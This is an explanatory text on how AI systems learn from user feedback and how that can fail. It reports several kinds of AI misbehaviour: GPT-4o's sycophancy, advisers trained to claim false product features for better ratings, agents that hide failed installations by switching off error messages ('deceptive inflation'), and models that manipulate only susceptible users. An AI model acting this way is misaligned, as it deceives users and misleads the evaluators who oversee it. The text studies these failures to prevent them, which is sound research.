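An edit shows what the person wanted instead, which a complaint may not. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao et al., 2024) describes a system in which a language model compares its drafts with the user's edited versions and describes her preference in words, such as "short sentences, no jargon". For a new document, the system finds the descriptions it wrote for similar documents and adds them to the prompt, so it can learn different preferences for emails and summaries. In tests, its drafts needed less editing than those from the comparison methods, though a language model played the user.

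An unedited draft is weaker evidence of what a user wants than an edited one. Suppose the effort of an edit offsets 1 unit of improvement for her, and she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. She will make an edit that improves the draft by 3 units with probability 0.88, but one that improves it by 0.5 with probability only 0.38. The absence of edits therefore suggests that she found no large faults, if she read the draft at all. Some edits also have nothing to do with taste. If she changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" to correct a fact, a system would be wrong to infer a preference from the change.

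### Mouse movements and gaze

Chang and colleagues tested whether people's preferences can be detected even when they type nothing. They had 59 online workers ask language models 1,336 questions about topics of their choice. A website recorded, about ten times a second, the mouse's position and, through the webcam, roughly where on the page the worker was looking. For 695 of the questions, workers saw two answers side by side and chose the better one.

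Models given only the question and the two answers predicted the choice correctly about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A classifier that also used mouse and gaze data reached 64 percent. Mouse data helped more than gaze data, particularly with long answers, which people have to scroll through. The 64 percent may be somewhat too high, because the researchers used the whole dataset to choose the most useful features before testing the classifier on parts of it.

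The earlier formula for yes-or-no answers gives at most 0.06 bits about the person's choice for a prediction that is right 64 percent of the time, compared with 0.19 for one that is right 75 percent of the time. But mouse and gaze data can be recorded without asking anyone for a rating. If one answer in fifty gets an explicit rating that is right 75 percent of the time, ratings supply an average of about 0.004 bits per answer, and mouse and gaze data could supply about 15 times as much. This comparison assumes that the errors are independent. If people linger over confusing answers, for example, recording more of them will not correct the error. The workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic, while ordinary users can glance at an answer and leave.

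### When learning from reactions makes a model worse

Systematic errors do more damage when a model keeps training on its own mistakes. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small language models work as shopping assistants for simulated users by day and trained them each night on the attempts a judge accepted. The experiments covered 127 such "lives", lasting from two weeks to a year.

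When the judge had access to the true outcome, the score on held-out shopping tasks rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged their own work reached 55 on average after a week but fell to 27 after two weeks. A model that judged itself still declined when it was given the user's reaction. Over a year, five such models peaked at 52 and ended at 5.

A separate judge that read only the user's request and reaction did better with plain-spoken users. With users who behaved more like real people, an early version of the judge scored politeness as approval. One shopper thanked the model warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave the attempt full marks even though the model had bought nothing. Three of the five models with this judge learned from such attempts on the first night and never recovered.

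Kongsilp then built a judge that first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the *result* and ignores it if not. Four of five models scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but only between 9 and 22 by day 60. Few reactions passed the test, so these models got about two lessons a day, versus about twenty for models trained on true outcomes. Nearly all the lessons were correct, and the study doesn't establish why the scores fell.

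Across 97 two-week runs, models that trained on a larger share of failed attempts ended with lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures. The first night gives better evidence, since all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 models that learned from a separate judge, seven trained on a failed attempt that night, and six of them ended with scores of 3 or less.

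These models were very small and learned little except how to complete a purchase. The instructions used to build the last judge also included an example very like the polite shopper's farewell, so its success with these users is not an independent test.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of this kind in a commercial product came from explicit ratings. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, behaviour that researchers call *sycophancy*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

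OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered it useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

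Adding the ratings with a small weight can be enough to cause this. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 0.5 lower on the ratings. The flattering answer gets the higher combined score when the ratings have more than 0.4 times the weight of the main signal.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and people seemed to like the new model in trials with a small share of users. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company decided to launch based on the other results. The user trials weren't an independent check, because they too measured whether people liked the answers at the time.

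OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users volunteer to try models before release. It also said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the measurements looked good. Its account is good evidence that the process failed, but weaker evidence about how much the ratings contributed, because the update combined several changes, including to how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI published no experiment that separated their effects.

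### How much weight each signal deserves

In Bayesian terms, the weight of a signal is

log [ P(signal | valued) / P(signal | not valued) ]

The estimates from Twitter notifications put this at 0.63 for a click and 2.6 for a reply, so a reply would count for about as much as four clicks. The later study of X suggests that a reply is almost no evidence of whether a post fits the person's values. The two studies measured different things, but the use of "See less often" clicks as the anchor may explain part of the gap. Someone who enjoys a quarrel has no reason to click "See less often", so the model would count her angry replies as signs of value.

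A reply therefore shouldn't have a fixed weight. Its text usually shows whether the person is pleased or objecting, and a language model can read it. Specific corrections and edits should get the most weight as evidence of the fault they address. Thanks should get much less, particularly from someone who can't check the result.

Among wordless signals, deliberate acts such as following an account or reposting appear to be better evidence of what users want than time spent. Mouse movements, gaze and lingering may help a system choose between answers that otherwise look equally good, but optimising for them directly risks rewarding whatever holds attention. Ratings need a separate check for anything that people tend to like against their own interest, and the GPT-4o tests fell short on this.

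Companies can also measure these weights. In their audit, Milli and colleagues report that many platforms already predict how users would answer short surveys about individual posts and use the predictions in ranking. They also report that this can increase the number of users who stay. If a company asks users about 400 randomly chosen articles they clicked on, and they say they valued 65 percent of them, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. To get the weight of a click, the company also has to ask about articles that people saw but didn't open. It would have to repeat the survey after changing the ranking, because a system that rewards clicks will find more articles that people open but don't value.

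## Feedback from people who cannot see the result or whom the agent influences

In 2017, researchers tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by using people's feedback. The people watched on video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked as if it was holding it. Their approval was good evidence that they wanted the hand to grasp the ball, but the training program treated it as evidence that they wanted the hand where it was. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite this case as an early example of a common fault.

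People judge what they believe an agent has done or what they believe will result. If the agent can affect those beliefs, it can earn better feedback by doing better work or by making its work look better, and training on the feedback rewards both. This is a kind of misspecification, but training makes the error grow. The woman whose portions are too big leaves lentils at the same rate whatever the meal assistant concludes, but a robot that has found a hand position that makes its work look better will use it every time.

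### Judging advice before and after the outcome

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but the shop has none. An honest adviser tells her so, and she buys nothing, which is worth 0 to her. Another adviser falsely tells her that the cheapest television has 8K, and she buys it, 90 percent sure that this is true. If a television at that price is worth 1 to her with 8K and −1 without it, she expects a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 when she leaves the shop. At home she discovers that it lacks 8K, so its value to her is −1. She would therefore rate the false advice 0.8 higher than the honest advice if asked at the shop door, but 1 lower if asked a day later.

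Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call these two ways of judging advice foresight and hindsight:

foresight value = E[ U(s, z) ], with s drawn from the person's own belief, b(s | z)

hindsight value = E[ U(s, z) ], with s drawn from a world model

Here s is the state of the world, such as the television's real resolution, and z is the person's state of mind after the conversation. U is how well she does in the end, given what she then chooses. A *world model* is a program that predicts what would happen. Her state of mind affects her choice in both formulas, as it should, because advice works by changing what people do. In the foresight value, it also affects what she thinks she will get, which gives the adviser a reason to mislead her.

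Liang and colleagues tested whether hindsight helps by training two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to give advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each conversation involved three options, each with a price and eight features. The adviser could see all the features, but the customer had to ask about them, and she needed one in particular. The group collected 10,000 training comparisons for each setting. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and chose the better of two conversations. In one condition it chose before learning the outcome, and in the other it first learned whether the purchase had the required feature.

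The group measured customers' utility on a scale from −1 to 1. Buying nothing scored 0, buying an unsuitable item scored −1, and buying a suitable item scored the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. Under immediate feedback, customers' ratings rose during training while their utility fell, whereas both rose with simulated outcomes. The table shows the final results for Llama-2-7B as a shopping adviser, with ratings rescaled to the same range as utility.

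| Training method | Feedback | Rating | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a separate reward model | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| With a separate reward model | After simulated outcomes | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Directly on the comparisons | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Directly on the comparisons | After simulated outcomes | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only unsuitable purchases have negative utility, and none has a utility below −1. An average of −0.71 therefore means that at least 71 percent of the simulated customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed, and they gave almost perfect ratings. The advisers trained on simulated outcomes got much lower ratings, so a company that chose advisers by rating would pick the wrong one. These advisers' utility of 0.18 is modest, though in some shops nothing was suitable and 0 was the best possible result.

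Training on immediate feedback about shopping also made Llama-3-8B worse at a task outside shopping. Its accuracy on a test of spotting made-up answers to questions fell from 0.57 to 0.50. After training on simulated outcomes instead, its accuracy was 0.58.

### Whether simulated outcomes are good enough

A language model simulated the customer, judged the conversations and predicted the outcomes, so these results might reflect how that model behaves rather than how people do. Liang and colleagues therefore also tested two Llama-3-8B shopping advisers on 200 people. Each person received a requirement, asked an adviser about the products and decided whether to buy. Buyers could return the product after learning whether it met the requirement.

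| | Adviser trained on immediate feedback | Adviser trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This is good evidence that the benefit isn't an artefact of the simulated customers. The early ratings in the first row revealed little, since people liked both advisers about equally. Among people who talked to the adviser trained on immediate feedback, these ratings had no significant correlation with utility.

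However, the simulated customers' ratings may be too high. On the scale from −1 to 1, a rating of 3.74 is only 0.37, far below the 0.95 or more in the simulations with Llama-2-7B. In a separate check, the 70B model preferred the same adviser as the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios. Ten scenarios aren't many, and a model that agreed with the majority only 74 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of matching it in all ten. The people in the main study also had no money at stake and chose from fixed questions with answers written in advance.

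The world model can also be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that its errors do no lasting harm if they don't depend on what the adviser said, because the adviser then can't gain by distorting the prediction. To ensure this, they keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt. When they used the small Llama-2-7B itself as the world model, utility still reached 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large world model.

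That answers the worry about manipulation, but the world model can still be wrong. If it always predicted that a feature missing from a product's description was present, an adviser trained on its predictions would learn to recommend products with vague descriptions. The risk is small for televisions, whose resolution anyone can look up. It is much larger for a diet, where the world model would have to forecast a cholesterol result and would have the same weaknesses as a surrogate.

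Slow outcomes also require a long simulation. The group proves that if the evaluator sees N steps of consequences, the comparison between two pieces of advice can still be wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, feedback based on 30 days of consequences can be off by up to 73 percent of the largest possible difference, and feedback based on 180 days can still be off by up to 16 percent.

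Finally, people giving feedback in hindsight can judge only what they have found out. In one conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest price. An adviser trained on simulated outcomes told her that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. She got a suitable dishwasher and never learned about the cheaper one, so she had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also trained some advisers with full information about all the options, which would deal with this case. A real shop could do the same, but an adviser on careers or medicine usually couldn't, because nobody knows how the options a person turned down would have worked out.

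### Work that the evaluator only partly sees

The customers were wrong about what would happen next. People can also be wrong about what an agent has already done, for example if it edits files or searches the web while they see only its final message. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what a standard program learns from such people. They assume that an evaluator sees some observation o, forms a belief about which sequence of states s produced it, and judges it by the average return under that belief:

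apparent return of o = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

B(s | o) is the probability she assigns to s after seeing o, and G(s) is the true return of s. A program built on the assumption that she saw everything treats the apparent return as the true one and trains the agent to maximise it.

In the paper's main example, an agent installs a driver on a user's computer and can then try to install a second program. The driver is worth 1 and the second program another 10. A failed attempt at the second program subtracts 5 from the total, or 6 if the agent hides the failure by switching off error messages. The evaluator sees only a log. If the log mentions only the driver, she can't tell whether the agent stopped there or tried the second program and hid the failure. Suppose she considers the two equally likely.

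| What the agent did after installing the driver | What the log shows | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed the second program | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| Failed and reported the error | One success, one error | −4 | −4 |
| Failed and hid the error | One success | −5 | −2 |
| Stopped | One success | 1 | −2 |

The hidden failure gets the same rating as a successful driver installation, and a better one than a reported failure. If the second program has a 50% chance of installing, an agent that reports errors averages a return of 3.5. An agent that hides them averages only 3 but appears to average 4.5, so training favours hiding. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the agent looks better because people overestimate it more.

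The agent would stop hiding errors here if the evaluator were more suspicious. If she put the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6, a log showing only one success would look worse to her than a log showing an error. But suspicion can also make the agent attempt installations it should skip. Suppose the second program has only a 10 percent chance of installing. The agent should then stop after the driver, for a return of 1, because trying the second program has an average return of −2.5. But if the evaluator puts the probability of a hidden failure at 0.9, stopping has an apparent return of −4.4. The agent therefore tries the second program anyway, with error messages on, to show that it isn't hiding anything.

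This is *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up true return so that people underestimate its return less. The paper compares it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss next steps. Lang and colleagues prove that if each state always produces the same observation, every harmful change caused by training on apparent returns involves deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

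Ideally, an evaluator's suspicion would match how often this agent actually hides failures. An evaluator who knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would give correct feedback on average, but the policy changes throughout training.

The examples are tiny and use simulated evaluators, but the inflation also happens with real people. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study by Wen and others in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead people who had too little time or skill to check answers and code. The people came to overestimate the models' performance.

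### Taking the evaluator's beliefs into account

A learner that knew what the evaluator believed could credit her feedback to the behaviour she had in mind. In the case of the robot hand, it would conclude that she likes to see the ball grasped. This corrects the choice model, but some ambiguity can remain. The learner can't rule out adding any change G′ to the returns for which

Σ B(s | o) · G′(s) = 0 for every observation o

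because such a change averages out in everything the evaluator might see. In the installation example, a successful second program produces the same log whether or not error messages were on. If she considers the two equally likely, her answers reveal only that they are worth 11 on average. They might be worth 11 each, or 21 with errors switched off and 1 with errors on, and an agent that settled on the second pair would hide errors. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can therefore lead to bad behaviour even in the original environment.

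In four versions of their examples, Lang and colleagues tested a learner that knew a simulated evaluator's beliefs exactly. It found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck, and the standard program found it in none. In the fourth, the learner still hid errors because of the remaining ambiguity. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns.

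Nobody holds a probability for every possible sequence of states in a computer, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of a few features. They write

true return of a trajectory ξ = λ(ξ) · R

rating of an observation o = ε(o) · R

where λ lists how strongly each feature is really present, ε lists how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, and R lists how much she values each one.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, a woman reviews computer code. She values working code at 1 and a security hole at −10. One piece of code works but has a hole that she misses, so she rates it 1. A learner designed to assume she saw the hole will infer that she doesn't mind holes. A second learner, which has correct information about what she saw, will infer nothing about holes from this rating. She then reviews another working piece, notices its hole and rates it −9. The second learner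 can now infer that she values a hole at −10 and correct the value of the first piece from 1 to −9, even though she never found out about its hole.

The evaluator therefore doesn't need to notice every flaw. In general, it is enough that the features of anything the agent could do are a weighted sum of the features she perceives in the examples she sees. If she never notices a security hole, her ratings contain no information about security holes, just as the map without lava contained no information about lava.

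The learner, on the other hand, needs correct information about which features matter to her, which of them are present in each thing the agent might do, and which of them she would notice. Lang and Forré relax this requirement a little. The learner's model can use different features from hers, as long as it can represent every combination of true returns and ratings that hers can, and leaves no ambiguity of its own.

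They suggest using a capable language model's internal representations as the features. To represent the evaluator's beliefs, a developer could show the model only what the evaluator saw, ask it to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, and the paper contains no experiments. An earlier version might well miss security holes, but not necessarily the ones the reviewer misses.

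Letting people see more would be simpler. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few expensive evaluations, in which people see everything the agent did, with many cheap ones, in which they don't. They also suggest letting evaluators ask the agent what it did, but no one yet knows how to reliably get true answers from a model that has learned to hide things.

### Users who are easier to influence

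People differ in how easily a model can mislead or flatter them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. They found that a model can learn to recognise the users on whom manipulation works and manipulate only them, while treating everyone else well.

This makes the problem hard to find. Suppose 2 percent of users are susceptible, and a company reads 100 randomly chosen conversations. The sample has an 87 percent chance of including at least one susceptible user, but on average it will include only two, and they will probably have given high ratings. The company would do better to test the model on the kinds of people the model might exploit, but it would first have to think of who they are. Ordinary ratings wouldn't help it do that, as OpenAI found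 with the GPT-4o update.

### When the person's values change

Liang's and Lang's groups both assume that what the person wants stays the same while her beliefs about the world are mistaken. An agent may also change what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order her a burger. If developers had trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. She would end up truly satisfied, though the earlier Alice might have been horrified.

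The later Alice knows what she eats and likes it, so her feedback isn't mistaken in the way the customers' ratings were. Asking her again in hindsight would not reveal a problem.

To describe such cases, Carroll and colleagues make the person's reward part of what the agent's actions can change:

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Here θ stands for everything that affects how she judges an action, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and θ′ is what θ becomes after the action a. The formula describes how she changes but not which θ should be used to judge the results, so somebody has to decide that separately.

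In the paper's main example, an app can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob currently values each showing at −100, but as a believer he would value it at 100. If showing him nothing counts as 0, then showing him ten theories totals −1,000 by his current values and 1,000 by the values he would have as a believer.

| Who judges each showing | Total for ten showings |
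|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at the time | 800 |
| Bob as a believer | 1,000 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained for long-term engagement in effect use the second row, because they count each click when it happens. Such a system accepts a loss of 100 at the first showing to gain 100 at each later one. A learner that assumed a single fixed reward would see nine favourable reactions out of ten and infer that Bob had liked conspiracy theories all along.

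Judging everything by the user's starting values avoids this, but it can entrench those values, a problem Carroll and colleagues call *reward lock-in*. Suppose a company learns a reward function from a user of a therapy chatbot, then trains the chatbot to maximise it over many conversations. If the user started out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot would encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Similarly, if Bob had been a conspiracy theorist when the app first learned his tastes, the app would keep him one.

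Most people would side with the Bob who hasn't yet seen the videos. But the same numbers could describe a woman who hates running and would come to love it, and many people would then side with her later self. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal description alone may not determine whose judgement should count. A similar question came up with the woman at the gym, whose preferences reversed without anyone influencing her. Here the agent can also choose which of the person's possible selves gives the feedback.

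Having the agent plan less far ahead is a partial remedy. An app that plans only for the next showing will avoid Bob's first −100 by not showing him conspiracy content. But if he already believes in conspiracies, it will keep showing them. Carroll and colleagues warn that a short planning horizon can remove some incentives to influence people but create others. It also makes the agent useless for anything whose benefits come late, such as a better diet.

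They also compare eight definitions of what an agent should maximise when a person's values can change. Each one either leads to influence that seems undesirable or is so cautious that in many settings the agent should do nothing. For example, an assistant might be allowed to act only if all of a person's possible selves would approve. It would never show Bob a conspiracy video, but it also could not encourage the reluctant runner or help the chatbot's user question his thoughts.

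Carroll and colleagues are nevertheless cautiously optimistic, because people can help friends whose wishes change without a theory of which of those wishes should count. They think AI assistants might learn to make similarly acceptable trade-offs. Such an assistant would probably need feedback on how it influences people as well as on how satisfied they are, preferably including some given before the influence took effect.
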